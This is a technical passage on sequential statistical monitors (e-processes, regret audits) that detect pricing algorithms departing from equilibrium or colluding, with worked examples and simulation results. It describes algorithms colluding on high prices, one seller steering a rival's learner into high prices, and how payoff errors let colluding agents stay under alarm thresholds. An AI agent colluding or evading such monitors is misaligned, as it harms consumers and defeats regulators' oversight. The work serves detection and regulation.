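The wealth is now an e-process and may not be a test supermartingale, because it can be expected to rise in rounds when mₜ is negative. Dividing the starting dollar among several fixed values of λ is still valid, because each portion stays below its own martingale. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2021) proved the corresponding result in *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* for a different bet, in which the wealth grows exponentially with the observations. They applied it to experiments that test many options at once, such as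 drug candidates.

Bets that vary from round to round can cause false alarms. Suppose the increment is +0.5 in every odd round and −0.5 in every even round. The running total alternates between 0.5 and 0, so the average null is true. A gambler who stakes nothing in odd rounds and λ = 1 in even rounds wins every bet, and the wealth grows by half every two rounds. It passes 20 in round 16, at 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, so a false alarm is certain. A gambler who stakes λ = 1 in every round would multiply the wealth by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 every two rounds and lose almost everything.

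Xu and colleagues used the same pattern, with rewards of −1 and +1, to prove that their exponential bets can lose validity when λ varies. The varying bet still validly tests the round-by-round null. The alternating player violates that null because it could have earned more by switching to the alternative in even rounds only, although always playing the alternative would have gained nothing overall.

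This restricts several of the methods for faster detection. Gauthier and colleagues let the operator estimate λ from past rounds, and Taga and colleagues train a neural network to choose bets according to the time remaining. Both methods stay within the false-alarm limit under the round-by-round null but can exceed it under the average null.

Monitors that open a new bet in every round have the same problem, because a bet opened late is equivalent to one that stakes nothing until then. Suppose the increment is +0.1 for 100 rounds and −0.1 for the next 100. The running total never falls below zero, so the average null holds throughout. A bet opened in round 1 with λ = 1 ends at 0.9¹⁰⁰ × 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, but a bet opened in round 101 with the same λ passes 10,000 within 97 rounds. Restarted bets are valid in general only if the expected increments sum to at least zero over every stretch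 of rounds. Since a stretch can be a single round, this requirement is equivalent to the round-by-round null.

### Allowing for regret

The average null is still too strict for the learner who started at 50/50. Its expected increment for "low" is −0.05 on the first day, and the running total falls toward −7 and does not recover. The operator has to allow a limited deficit in that total to count such a seller as compliant.

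A tolerance of ε = 0.05 would be enough for this learner, which never misses more than 0.05 per day on average. But a seller that starts by pricing high 90% of the time would miss 0.09 on the first day. No-regret algorithms limit the total loss, often to c√t after t rounds for some constant c, but generally not the loss on any one day.

The wealth formula shows how much room this total requires. With a tolerance of ε, the gambler's factor is 1 − λ(X + ε), and the earlier inequality becomes

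Wₜ ≤ Mₜ × exp(−λ(m₁ + … + mₜ + εt)).

If the expected increments never add up to less than −c√t, the exponent is at most λ(c√t − εt). The expression c√t − εt is largest when √t = c/(2ε), where it equals c²/(4ε). The wealth therefore never exceeds M by more than a factor of

exp(λc²/(4ε)).

Raising the alarm threshold by this factor restores the false-alarm limit. For c = 1 and ε = 0.05, the worst moment is round 100, when the learner may have missed a total of 10 and the tolerance covers 5. The threshold must therefore rise by a factor of e^(5λ), which is 1.28 for λ = 0.05 and 12.2 for λ = 0.5.

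The derivation has four conditions:

- The operator fixes λ in advance, below 1/(1 + ε). If the starting dollar is spread over several values of λ, each portion has to be divided by its own factor.
- The operator knows c in advance. Taking c from the seller's own documentation means trusting it, and calibrated-regret audits are one attempt to measure regret from outside.
- The regret limit holds after every round and for every alternative action that the operator monitors. If it can fail with probability δ, the false-alarm limit rises from α to α + δ.
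- The limit applies to expected payoffs, averaged over the learner's own random choices. Many algorithms guarantee this against any sequence of rivals' actions, which is sufficient if the learner's random draw is independent of what its rivals do in the same round.

The larger factor for λ = 0.5 is not a reason to bet cautiously. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and both sellers price high every day, so that each misses 0.1 a day.

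| λ | Increase in threshold | Rounds to alarm without regret allowance | Rounds to alarm with regret allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.28 times | about 1,755 | about 1,855 |
| 0.5 | 12.2 times | 178 | 279 |
| 0.95 | 116 times | 95 | 197 |

The allowance adds about 100 rounds in every row because a larger bet raises the threshold but also makes the wealth grow faster, and the two effects nearly cancel. For a deviation that gains η per round, the added delay is about c²/(4ε(η − ε)) rounds. This is smallest, at c²/η², when ε is half of η.

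No valid monitor can avoid a wait of this order. A learner with a regret limit of √t can miss out on a gain of 0.1 in each of the first 100 rounds and still be compliant, because its total regret is then 10, which equals √100. Over those rounds, its record may look exactly like that of a seller that will never stop missing 0.1. A test that limits false alarms to 5% for the learner therefore has at most a 5% chance of catching the persistent seller within 100 rounds. If the missed gain is only 0.01 per round, this period lasts 10,000 rounds.

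The same allowance can fix restarted bets if the learner's regret stays below c√k over every stretch of k consecutive rounds. This condition is stronger than a limit on regret since round 1, because the learner has to keep adapting even after a long history. Experiments with pricing agents can help to estimate c for real sellers.

### Known learning rules and changing baselines

An operator who knows exactly how a seller learns doesn't need a regret allowance. The agreed strategy in the strategy test can depend on the past, as long as the operator can calculate it before each round. The learner that started at 50/50 should price low with probability 79% on day 134, after raising its odds of doing so by 1% a day for 133 days. The operator puts that probability in the denominator of the day's likelihood ratio, and the expected ratio is 1 if the seller is following the rule. To calculate the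 probability, the operator needs the algorithm, its settings and every input it used. With the wrong learning rate, the calculated probabilities would drift from the true ones, and a compliant seller could set off the alarm.

Sometimes the operator knows only the limits within which compliant behaviour varies. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes*, Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024) studied how to monitor data whose distribution changes from round to round both before and after the departure. They tested their method on COVID-19 infection counts and on the tracks of aircraft approaching an airport near Pittsburgh.

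Their monitor is a version of CUSUM designed for the hardest case. It compares the permitted baseline that looks most like a departure with the departure that looks most like a permitted baseline. Suppose compliant sellers may price high with probability up to 55% on weekdays and 75% at weekends, and the operator wants to detect probabilities of at least 70% and 90%. The likelihood ratio then compares 70% with 55% on weekdays and 90% with 75% at weekends. In the hardest case, log-wealth grows by about 0.054 per day, averaged over the week, so an alarm at a threshold of 10,000 takes about 169 days.

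The method guarantees an average run length but does not limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It requires the operator to know the families of possible distributions before and after the change, and each pair of families must have a hardest case. Larger observations must always be stronger evidence of a departure. The rounds must also be independent given the time of the change, which excludes a seller whose price today depends on yesterday's profit.

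The false-alarm guarantee in this example holds even if a seller keeps learning from past prices, as long as its probability of pricing high stays below each day's ceiling. As with the fixed 55% limit for gradual drift, the guarantee does not require independence.

### Information from outside the test

"Given the past" means given a particular record, and an operator who also watches a second market, as in the e-BH example, may know more than that record contains. Suppose a compliant seller tosses a fair coin each day to choose its price, and the operator bets half its wealth on "high" each time. The evening before, the seller posts the price in the second market, where the operator can see it. An operator who stops just before the first low price never loses a bet. Its expected wealth when it stops is 2, twice the limit for an e-process.

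The alarm at 20 is still safe because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20, regardless of when anyone chooses to stop. In the coin example, the operator reaches 20 before stopping only if the first eight prices are all high, which has a probability of 1/256. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2026) proves more generally that if a limit on the probability of an alarm holds for every stopping rule based on the test's own record, it also holds for stopping rules that use more information.

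The extra information can invalidate the wealth itself as a measure of evidence. An operator might report the wealth, average it with the result of another test or use it in e-BH to list profitable deviations. Choe and Ramdas demonstrate the problem using the example of a portfolio manager who tests whether days of high volatility occur at random. One test uses only a summary of how unusual each day is compared with earlier ones. In simulations where the days really were random, they stopped this test after the first five calm days in a row, a pattern that the summary does not reveal. Over 10,000 runs, the average wealth at that point was 1.39, compared with 0.25 for a test built on the full data.

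The remedy is to shrink the evidence before using it. Choe and Ramdas show that the formulas that make it safe to use a process's highest past wealth, which replace a value M with, for example, √M − 1, also make the process valid under any richer record. Other formulas shrink large values less, dividing M by roughly the square of its logarithm. They also prove that any method that works for every e-process must make some adjustment of this kind.

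Using outside information to choose the bets is much worse than using it to choose when to stop. If the operator in the coin example staked everything each day on the price it had already seen in the second market, its money would double daily and pass 20 on day 5, so a false alarm would be certain. The operator must therefore base each bet on a record for which the null hypothesis constrains the next round. A seller that randomises can be compliant given the public prices yet completely predictable to someone with its logs.

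## When the monitor's model of the game is wrong or out of date

A regret allowance protects sellers that are still learning, but using one requires the operator to know what every price would have earned. A seller with cost c per unit that charges a price p earns (p − c) × x(p), where x(p) is the demand for its product at that price, given its rivals' prices. The operator sees how much the seller sold at the posted price, but to calculate the payoff increment for another price, it also needs the seller's cost and the demand at that other price, which no customer saw. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that supplying these payoffs may require a model of the environment. Errors in that model can push the probability of a false alarm above its limit or hide real departures.

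### How a payoff error causes false alarms

Suppose a compliant seller would earn the same on average by switching to some alternative price. Its true payoff increment is −0.15 in five rounds out of eight and +0.25 in the other three, which averages zero. The operator overstates the alternative's profit by 0.05 in every round, so it records increments of −0.2 and +0.2, with a mean of −0.05 and a mean square of 0.04. At λ = 0.5, the gambler's log-wealth grows on average by

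5/8 × log 1.1 + 3/8 × log 0.9 ≈ 0.02

per round. It passes the price game's threshold of 80 after about 220 rounds, and a false alarm is certain eventually. A stricter limit only postpones it. Lowering α from 5% to 0.1% raises the threshold to 4,000, which the wealth reaches after about 410 rounds.

The direction of the effect is predictable for errors in cost. A lower price sells more units, so an operator who underestimates the cost per unit overestimates the profit from a price cut, and compliant sellers appear to be passing up profit. An operator who overestimates the cost underestimates that profit, and sellers with high prices can appear to have no reason to cut them.

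### Which equilibria leave room for error

Overstating an alternative's payoff causes false alarms only if the error is larger than the seller's margin, which is the average amount the seller would actually lose by switching. This margin varies widely across the price game's equilibria.

| Equilibrium of the price game | Smallest margin per round |
|---|---|
| One seller high, the other low | 0.1 |
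| Equal chances of high–high, high–low and low–high, on an intermediary's advice | 0.033 |
| Each seller high with probability 2/3 | 0 |

When one seller prices high and the other low, each strictly prefers its own price, so an average error of less than 0.1 does no harm. The mixed equilibrium lacks this protection because the actions in use all earn the same, so any persistent overstatement gives the gambler an advantage.

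A tolerance as large as the biggest possible error restores the false-alarm limit but hides deviations. If the operator's payoff figures may be off by 0.05 in either direction, the operator needs a tolerance of 0.05 to protect compliant sellers. The operator may also have understated the alternative's payoff by 0.05, so it can count on detecting only gains above 0.1. Two sellers who always price high each forgo a gain of exactly 0.1, so they could escape detection even though an error of 0.05 is only about 7% of the 0.7 that a low price earns against a high-priced rival.

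Economists who test how firms compete face a similar problem. *Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) compares absolute tests, which check whether one model of competition fits the data, with relative tests, which check which of two models fits better. If the researcher's model of demand or cost is wrong, an absolute test rejects even the true model of conduct in a large enough sample, but a relative test can still favour it. In the paper's example, firms price as a monopoly would, and the researcher has misjudged how customers switch between products. With enough data, the absolute test rejects both monopoly and perfect competition, while the relative test favours monopoly as long as its predicted markups are closer to the true ones.

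The payoff test checks absolute fit on a sample that grows without limit. An operator could instead bet on whether a collusive model predicts prices better than a competitive one, but the false-alarm limit would then apply to that comparison, not to whether the agents are in equilibrium. A relative test also needs data that can distinguish the two models. In the yogurt market, Duarte and colleagues found that some commonly used sources of variation gave the test essentially no power.

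### When the game changes

A model that was right at the start can go out of date. In the table, "valid" means the false-alarm limit still holds for agents that comply.

| Change | Payoff test with old payoffs | Strategy test with old agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost or demand shock | False alarms or missed deviations, unless the ranking of prices stays the same | Valid, but flags sellers that adapt |
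| New rival | False alarms or missed deviations; does not cover the rival | Valid for the original sellers; does not cover the rival |
| New product or price | Valid for the old alternatives if the operator knows the new payoffs; misses gains from the new one | Immediate alarm when a seller first uses it |
| Changed market rules | False alarms or missed deviations if payoffs change | Valid, but flags sellers if the rules prevent the agreed play |
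| State that only the sellers observe | False alarms or missed deviations | False alarms if the state persists |

Suppose Seller 1 prices low and Seller 2 prices high when the cost of the product rises for both. A low-priced seller loses more profit because it sells more units. Against a high-priced rival, the profit from a low price falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the profit from a high price falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Both sellers pricing high is now an equilibrium. If the sellers switch to it when monitoring starts, the old payoff table still gives each an increment of −0.1 a day for "low", and at λ = 1 the alarm comes on day 46, as it does for colluding sellers. If the operator uses the new profit of 0.5 but still expects a low price to earn 0.7, the increment is −0.2 a day and the alarm comes sooner, on day 25.

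If Seller 1 instead ignores the cost rise and keeps pricing low, it forgoes 0.1 a day in profit. The old table shows a gain of 0.1, so the monitor raises no alarm. A demand shock that halves every profit does not cause this error, because it does not change which price earns more.

A new rival can have the same effect as the cost rise. Suppose an entrant always prices low, and each original seller then earns nothing by pricing low and 0.2 by pricing high. Both original sellers should now price high. An operator who still uses the two-seller table again raises a false alarm on day 46. The strategy test remains valid for the original sellers, but it will flag them for adapting unless the agreement allows for entry.

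A new product or price requires new processes, and the operator should set aside part of α for them in advance. In the price game, the operator could give each of the four existing processes 1% and keep 1% for a future price. All the thresholds would then be 100 instead of 80, which would delay the alarm for two colluding sellers from day 46 to day 49. The operator also has to add the new price to the agreed strategy before anyone uses it, or the first use will set off the strategy test.

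Market rules can change payoffs, available actions or what the agents know. If the marketplace bans the low price, both sellers must price high, and a payoff test that still includes the low price flags them on day 46. If a law bans the intermediary and the sellers return to the mixed equilibrium, the payoff test correctly raises no alarm, but a strategy test based on the intermediary's old advice raises one the first time both sellers price low. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes recent California and New York laws as attempts to suppress implicit communication between pricing algorithms.

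The timing of price changes also matters. The payoff increment holds the rival's price fixed, but a rival that can see a price cut and respond the same day may eliminate the expected gain. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports that when algorithms update at different times, collusive outcomes depend strongly on the information they use to set prices.

### States that only the sellers observe

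Suppose Seller 2 always prices high, and demand is strong on half the days and weak on the others. On strong days, Seller 1 earns 0.8 from a high price and 0.7 from a low one. On weak days, it earns 0.4 from a high price and 0.7 from a low one. Seller 1 can see demand, so it prices high on strong days and low on weak ones, which is the best it can do.

An operator who sees only prices uses the average payoffs of 0.6 and 0.7. Each day that Seller 1 prices high, the operator records a missed profit of 0.1, although the seller gained 0.1. At λ = 1, the false alarm comes after 46 high prices, or about 92 days. An alternative's average payoff can be a poor estimate of what it would have earned on the days when the seller chose something else.

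The strategy test can fail in a different way, by flagging a compliant seller when the operator ignores the state of demand. Suppose the agreement is to price high with probability 90% in strong demand and 50% in weak demand, and the operator tests against the average, 70%, every day. This is harmless if each day's state is an independent coin toss. But if strong demand lasts for a whole season, the seller will price high 90% of the time, as agreed. The log-wealth of a bet on 90% then grows by about 0.12 per day on average, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 26 days.

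### Updating the model

An operator who learns of a change before it takes effect can switch to the new payoff table and keep the accumulated wealth rather than restart the test. The payoff bet needs a correct table only for the current round, so the test then checks whether the agents are in equilibrium in each day's game.

If the operator discovers the change late, it can recalculate the wealth for the affected rounds using the correct payoffs and the original betting fractions. The corrected payoffs must come from a source independent of the actions under test, because otherwise the operator could choose payoffs that make past play look suspicious. Observed profits can reveal errors in the payoffs for prices that sellers post, but not for prices they never post.

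### Moving from one equilibrium to another

Even with a perfect payoff table, the payoff test misses moves between equilibria, including moves that raise both sellers' profits. In the mixed equilibrium, each seller earns about 0.467 a day. Suppose they start following an intermediary that recommends high–high on half the days, high–low on a quarter and low–high on a quarter. A seller advised to price high faces a high-priced rival two times out of three, so it would earn 0.467 at either price. A seller advised to price low knows that its rival is pricing high, so it earns most by following the advice. Neither can gain by deviating, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Each seller now earns 0.525, an increase of one eighth.

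A strategy test on the pair of prices can detect the move. Each of the three price combinations in the new pattern is 1.125 times as likely as under the mixed equilibrium. A bet on the new pattern therefore grows by 12.5% every day and passes 20 times its starting value on day 26.

The operator must still choose the right equilibrium as the agreed strategy. A Nash equilibrium computed in advance may be a poor choice for learning agents. Hartline and colleagues prove that for any algorithm whose internal regret vanishes against an opponent that adapts gradually, there are games in which average play stays a fixed distance from Nash equilibrium. In a simplified version of the proof, a player has three actions that earn ½, −1 and 0 in the first half of the game and −1, 1 and 0 in the second half. No fixed action has a positive total, but a player with no internal regret must exploit the change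 and earn at least ¼ per round. This is more than a Nash equilibrium allows, because a player's average payoff there is no higher than that of its best fixed action.

The theorem concerns games built to produce this result. Hartline and colleagues also cite proofs that some learning algorithms do reach Nash equilibrium in certain auctions and price competitions. An operator that uses a Nash equilibrium as the benchmark needs evidence that its market is of this kind.

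### Estimating payoffs from the seller's own price changes

Computer scientists at Northwestern University have worked out an audit that does not need a demand model. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that sellers prove from their own records that they are responding well to the market. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, extend the audit to sellers that never use some prices. The two papers use three measures of regret:

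- *Calibrated regret* is another name for internal regret, measured here per round.
- *Plausible regret* is the lowest calibrated regret over all the costs that the regulator considers possible.
- *Pessimistic regret* is the highest calibrated regret that is consistent with the recorded sales, given that the record shows nothing about prices the seller never used.

If T is the number of rounds, the calibrated regret of a seller with cost c is

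R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ E[(σ(p) − c) xₜ(σ(p)) − (p − c) xₜ(p)],

where σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, xₜ is the demand in round t, and the expectation is over the seller's price distribution in that round.

The seller records the probability of each price, the price it drew and the resulting sales. To estimate demand, the auditor divides the sales at the posted price by the probability of that price and enters zero for every other price. For example, if the seller posts a low price with probability 10% and would sell 0.5 units at that price, the estimate for the low price is 5 in rounds when it is posted and 0 in other rounds, which averages 0.5. The method works even if demand changes in every round, whether from a demand shock or a new rival, but it assumes that the seller's cost stays constant.

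The 2024 audit requires every price to have a positive probability in every round, which a seller can ensure by occasionally choosing a price at random. The refined audit drops this requirement and assigns each unused price the highest demand that the record allows. This is the estimated demand at the nearest lower price in use, since demand cannot rise with price. If the seller uses no lower price, the audit assumes the maximum demand of 1. A seller that posts the same price every day will usually fail, because it has no evidence that a lower price would not have sold far more. If the price probabilities change slowly, the auditor can estimate them from the frequencies of recent prices instead of relying on the seller's records.

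With k possible prices up to a maximum p̄, the refined audit needs

T ≥ 2 log(2k²/α) × (k p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

rounds, where π is the smallest positive probability that the seller gives to any price and r is the target regret. A seller with pessimistic regret of at most r at its true cost then passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose pessimistic regret is at least 2r at every possible cost fails with probability at least 1 − α.

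For ten prices up to 1, r = 0.05, π = 1% and α = 5%, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds. Choosing each price with at least 1% probability can also raise the seller's regret by up to 0.1, which is twice the target. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is large and suggest the audit for online markets with very frequent transactions.

### Why the audit uses calibrated regret

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a regulator could audit external regret instead, which would enforce coarse correlated equilibrium. An example in the 2024 paper by Hartline and colleagues shows what such an audit could miss. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuations of the two products are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.3 and everyone else 0.66.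 Seller 2 always charges 0.66.

Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer, and no single price would earn it more than 0.177, so its external regret is not positive. But it would earn about 0.013 more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66. Calibrated regret includes this gain. The payoff test can detect it only by using the processes for correlated equilibrium.

This problem can arise without private information. In the refined paper, Hartline and colleagues prove that a seller can lead a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm into high prices for a constant fraction of rounds, even as both sellers' external regret vanishes. Such prices cannot persist if both sellers' calibrated regret vanishes. Low calibrated regret in one seller does not rule them out, because its rival may be manipulating it, so the audit has to cover every seller.

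### What happens when the regulator does not know costs

The refined paper also simulates two sellers that use Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error how much each action is worth. Their costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and they set prices for a million rounds. In most of the 100 runs they ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the equilibrium with the highest profits.

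Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, a regulator who knew the true cost would flag the seller, but one who thought the cost could be 0.3 would let it pass. These comparisons leave out the audit's margin for statistical error. At the simulated rate of exploration, that margin would be about 150 after a million rounds, far more than any possible regret, so the formal audit would fail every seller.

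A payoff test can still fail when the regulator knows demand exactly but assumes the wrong cost for a seller. Against a rival at 0.65, a seller with a cost of 0.1 earns about 0.006 more per round by charging 0.50 than by charging 0.60. A payoff test for this market has 38 processes, one for each of the 19 prices of each seller, so its threshold is 760. With the correct cost and λ = 1, it would raise the alarm after about 1,090 rounds. If the operator assumed a cost of 0.25 or 0.3 instead, the seller's best price would appear to be 0.60 and the test would never raise an alarm.

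Hartline and colleagues conclude that a regulator should investigate the market to narrow the range of reasonable costs. They connect this to the "rule of reason" in US antitrust law, under which a court examines a practice in context instead of banning it outright.

### What an anytime audit would require

Both audits fix T in advance, and the 2024 paper leaves open whether an audit could run continuously. A simple solution is to divide α among the rounds, as with the restarted monitors, giving round t a share proportional to 1/t². In the example with ten prices, this roughly doubles the margin for error at round one million. The regulator could then check after every round, but the audit would still need an enormous amount of data.

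An operator could also put the audit's demand estimates into the payoff bet. Suppose Seller 2 always prices high, and Seller 1 prices high with probability 90% and low with probability 10%. The operator knows these probabilities and sees the profits but does not know the payoff table. To test whether Seller 1 should switch from high to low, the operator multiplies the wealth by 1 − 0.6λ after a high price and by 1 + λ × 0.7 × 0.9/0.1 after a low one. The expected factor is 1 + 0.09λ, because Seller 1 would gain 0.1 by switching on the 90% of days when it prices high. If low prices were no more profitable than high ones, the expected factor would be at most 1.

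With the best betting fraction, this wealth reaches 80 after about 4,300 rounds, compared with about 51 rounds for an operator who knows the payoffs and uses λ = 1. If Seller 1 prices low only 1% of the time, the wait rises to about 39,000 rounds. Most of the evidence comes from the rare days when the seller tries the alternative.

For prices that the seller never uses, a monitor that presumes compliance has to assume the lowest demand consistent with the record, so it may miss profitable deviations to those prices. The operator cannot copy the audit's pessimistic estimates, because they overstate what the unused prices would have earned and so cause false alarms. The audit can use them because it requires the seller to prove that its regret is low.

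If the operator does not know the seller's cost, it can calculate a separate wealth for each possible cost and raise the alarm only when the lowest wealth reaches the threshold. This lowest wealth is an e-process as long as the true cost is one of those considered and stays constant. If the cost can change from round to round, the operator must use the lowest factor in each round, which makes high prices even harder to detect.

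## What simulated games show

In a simulated game, the researcher sets the payoffs and programs the agents, so the monitor's model of the game is exactly right. The proofs give upper limits on false alarms and detection times, and simulations show how far below those limits a monitor's results fall. Gauthier and colleagues simulated the payoff test in two games and the strategy test in two others.

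### False alarms

The first game was the two-player matching game from the worked example. Both players kept to its mixed equilibrium, in which Player 1 plays A with probability 5/7 and Player 2 plays A with probability 5/11. The payoff test ran 300 times, for 4,000 rounds each, with a fixed bet of λ = 0.05. The permitted false-alarm probability was 20%, so the threshold was 4/0.2 = 20. Three runs (1%) produced a false alarm.

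Gauthier and colleagues then tried larger bets and stricter limits, again with 300 runs for each combination.

| λ | Limit 20% | Limit 10% | Limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 7.7% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.15 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.40 | 15.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |

Every rate is below its limit, but the rate in the first row is as low as 1% more because the runs were short than because small bets are safe. At λ = 0.05, chance typically shifts the logarithm of the most volatile wealth by only about 1.5 over 4,000 rounds, and an alarm requires a rise of 3. Every bet is exactly fair in this equilibrium, so the wealth would keep fluctuating, and over a much longer run the false-alarm rate would come closer to the 15% found at λ = 0.4. That rate is still below 20% because wealth overshoots the threshold and because a run in which two processes reach it counts as only one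 false alarm.

A sample of 300 runs is also too small to confirm a 5% limit by itself. With λ = 0.4, there were nine false alarms in 300 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The proof is the reason to trust the limit, and it applies here because the simulated players draw their actions independently from a fixed equilibrium.

### Detection in the two-player game

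To test detection, Gauthier and colleagues had Player 1 play A 85% of the time and Player 2 play A 65% of the time. Each player could then gain about 0.03 per round by always playing A. They compared an alarm that sounds when one wealth reaches 20 with the e-BH alarm, which also sounds when two wealths are at least 10. Over 300 runs, the e-BH alarm was 1.15 times faster on average.

Lowering the target from 20 to 10 reduces the required log-growth by a factor of 1.3. The actual speed-up was smaller because both processes have to reach 10, whereas the other alarm goes off when either one reaches 20.

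For a single gain of η = 0.05, with λ = 0.1, the average time to an alarm was about 775 rounds at α = 10% and 911 rounds at α = 5%. Dividing the logarithm of the threshold by the expected log-growth per round gives 764 and 907, close to the simulated delays. The general bound for this gain is about 16,000 rounds, even if the operator knows η.

Larger bets led to faster detection in every setting, up to the largest fraction tried, 0.4. All these runs used a fixed λ. For an operator who does not know η, Gauthier and colleagues propose running the payoff test with an even spread over λ, but they did not simulate that version.

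### Twenty players and sixty possible deviations

A larger experiment used rock-paper-scissors with 20 players. In each round, every player chose one action and played it against the other 19. A player's score for the round was the average over those 19 matchups, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Fifteen players chose each action with probability 1/3. The other five chose rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each.

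With three actions per player, the payoff test had 60 processes, so at α = 20% the single threshold was 300. Gauthier and colleagues ran 200 trials of 3,000 rounds with λ = 0.05. They also tried screening, in which the monitor used the first 50 rounds to rank the 60 deviations by missed payoff, then tested only the top 10 on later rounds. This lowered the single threshold to 50.

| Mean rounds to an alarm | All 60 deviations | Best 10 after screening |
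|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 2,025 | 1,438 |
| e-BH | 1,248 | 802 |

e-BH has a larger advantage here than in the two-player game because many wealths grow together. It raises an alarm once fifteen wealths reach 20, while the other alarm requires one wealth to reach 300.

The false-alarm limit still holds after screening, because the monitor starts betting only after round 50 and each bet is fair given everything that happened before it. But screening works only if the departure is already visible in the first 50 rounds. If the five players had started to favour rock in round 1,000, the ranking would have reflected only chance, and the monitor might have discarded the deviations that later became profitable.

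Most of the alarms were for the 15 compliant players. A player who mixes evenly earns 0.5 on average against any opponents. When five of the 19 opponents favour rock, always playing paper earns about 0.553, so a compliant player misses out on 0.053 per round. A rock-favouring player faces only four others like itself, so it misses out on 0.042. At λ = 0.05, the wealth for "always paper" therefore takes about 2,200 rounds to reach 300 for a compliant player and about 2,750 for a biased one. There are also three times as many compliant players, which makes an alarm for one of them even more likely.

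### Deviations of known and unknown size

The other two simulations evaluated the strategy test. Here ε is the size of the deviation, not the tolerance. An agent follows the agreed strategy with weight 1 − ε and another strategy with weight ε. Under the test's inverse-square rule, detection time should grow as 1/ε² for small ε.

In grid soccer, an attacker carries a ball across a 5-by-4 grid against a defender whose moves fail a quarter of the time. Gauthier and colleagues computed a Nash equilibrium, but it gave some actions a probability of zero, and a single such action would have triggered the alarm. They therefore smoothed the strategy by mixing in 5% random play, which gives each of the five actions a probability of at least 1%. The smoothed strategy is close to the equilibrium but is not an exact equilibrium.

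The deviating attacker was timid, moving toward the goal 90% less often than the smoothed strategy prescribes and waiting or retreating instead. The researchers tested weights for this behaviour from 5% to 50%, running 150 trials at each weight and supplying the weight to the monitor. They report that detection times followed the 1/ε² curve.

The simulated games are evidence about the shape of the curve but not its height, because the curve was scaled to pass through the measured time at ε = 50%. The inverse-square law is also meant for small deviations, and 50% is a large one. In a position where the equilibrium attacker always moves toward the goal, log-wealth grows by about 1.09 per move at ε = 50% and 0.031 at ε = 5%. The ratio is 36, whereas the inverse-square law would give 100.

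The predator–prey game tested a monitor that was not given ε, the weight on the deviating strategy. Three predators hunted one prey on a 10-by-10 grid. The agreed strategy was a random walk, with each of five actions equally likely, and one predator mixed in a strategy of chasing the prey. The monitor divided its starting dollar among bets on weights of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. In one sample run with a true weight of 60%, the monitor's wealth rose to 9.5 after four moves, fell to 4.3 when the predator stayed still, and passed the threshold of 20 on the eighth move.

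Gauthier and colleagues again report 1/ε² scaling, for true weights from 5% to 80%. The result is doubtful at 5%, which is halfway between the random walk and the smallest bet, 10%. In a position where two of the five actions bring the predator closer, the 10% bet grows by only about 0.00003 per move, compared with 0.0015 for a bet on the true weight. Their detection bound for a list of candidates does not cover this case, because it requires the true strategy to be on the list.

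### From rounds to calendar time

The practical meaning of these numbers depends on how often the agents act.

| Result | Rounds | One round a day | One an hour | One a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy test with new bets each round, switch from 50/50 to 70/30 | 112 | 16 weeks | 5 days | 2 minutes |
| Rock-paper-scissors, e-BH after screening | 802 | 2.2 years | 33 days | 13 minutes |
| Two-player game, gain of 0.05 | 911 | 2.5 years | 38 days | 15 minutes |
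| Rock-paper-scissors, single threshold | 2,025 | 5.5 years | 12 weeks | 34 minutes |
| Average run length of 10,000 | 10,000 | 27 years | 14 months | 2.8 hours |
| Regret audit with ten prices | 6.8 billion | 19 million years | 776,000 years | 215 years |

The payoff test is too slow to detect small gains in a market with daily prices, because costs and rivals would probably change within the two and a half years it needs. It is fast enough for agents that trade every second. At that speed, however, a monitor that allows an average of one false alarm per 10,000 rounds could raise several a day. A 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm does not depend on the speed of play.

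The rock-paper-scissors times are for a 20% limit. At 5%, the single threshold would rise from 300 to 1,200 and the wait would be about a quarter longer.

Each round has to record a new decision. Suppose a seller tosses a fair coin every hour to set its price, and the operator logs the price every second, treating each entry as a new toss. If the first price is high, a bet that high prices come up 70% of the time multiplies the wealth by 1.4 each second and raises a false alarm after nine seconds.

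### Conditions missing from these games

In all four games, the agents followed fixed strategies and did not learn, and any deviation began in the first round. None of the agents ran on a language model. The monitor always had the correct payoffs or the exact agreed strategy. Gauthier and colleagues leave the response of learning agents for future work, and Capitaine and colleagues analyse test-then-punish only in theory. Newer simulations cover some of the conditions missing from these games, but none tests for equilibrium play.

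*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) includes a test in which the change comes partway through a run. A barrier certificate is a function used to prove that a controlled system stays within safe limits, and the monitor bets that the certificate is wrong. The false alarm rate was at most 0.5% on one valid system and zero on another, well below the permitted rate. When an attack began after a long normal period, fixed bets had already lost evidence, as the calculations for late drift predict. Splitting the money among several bets did not always help, because the losing bets could dilute a winning one enough to keep the total below the alarm threshold.

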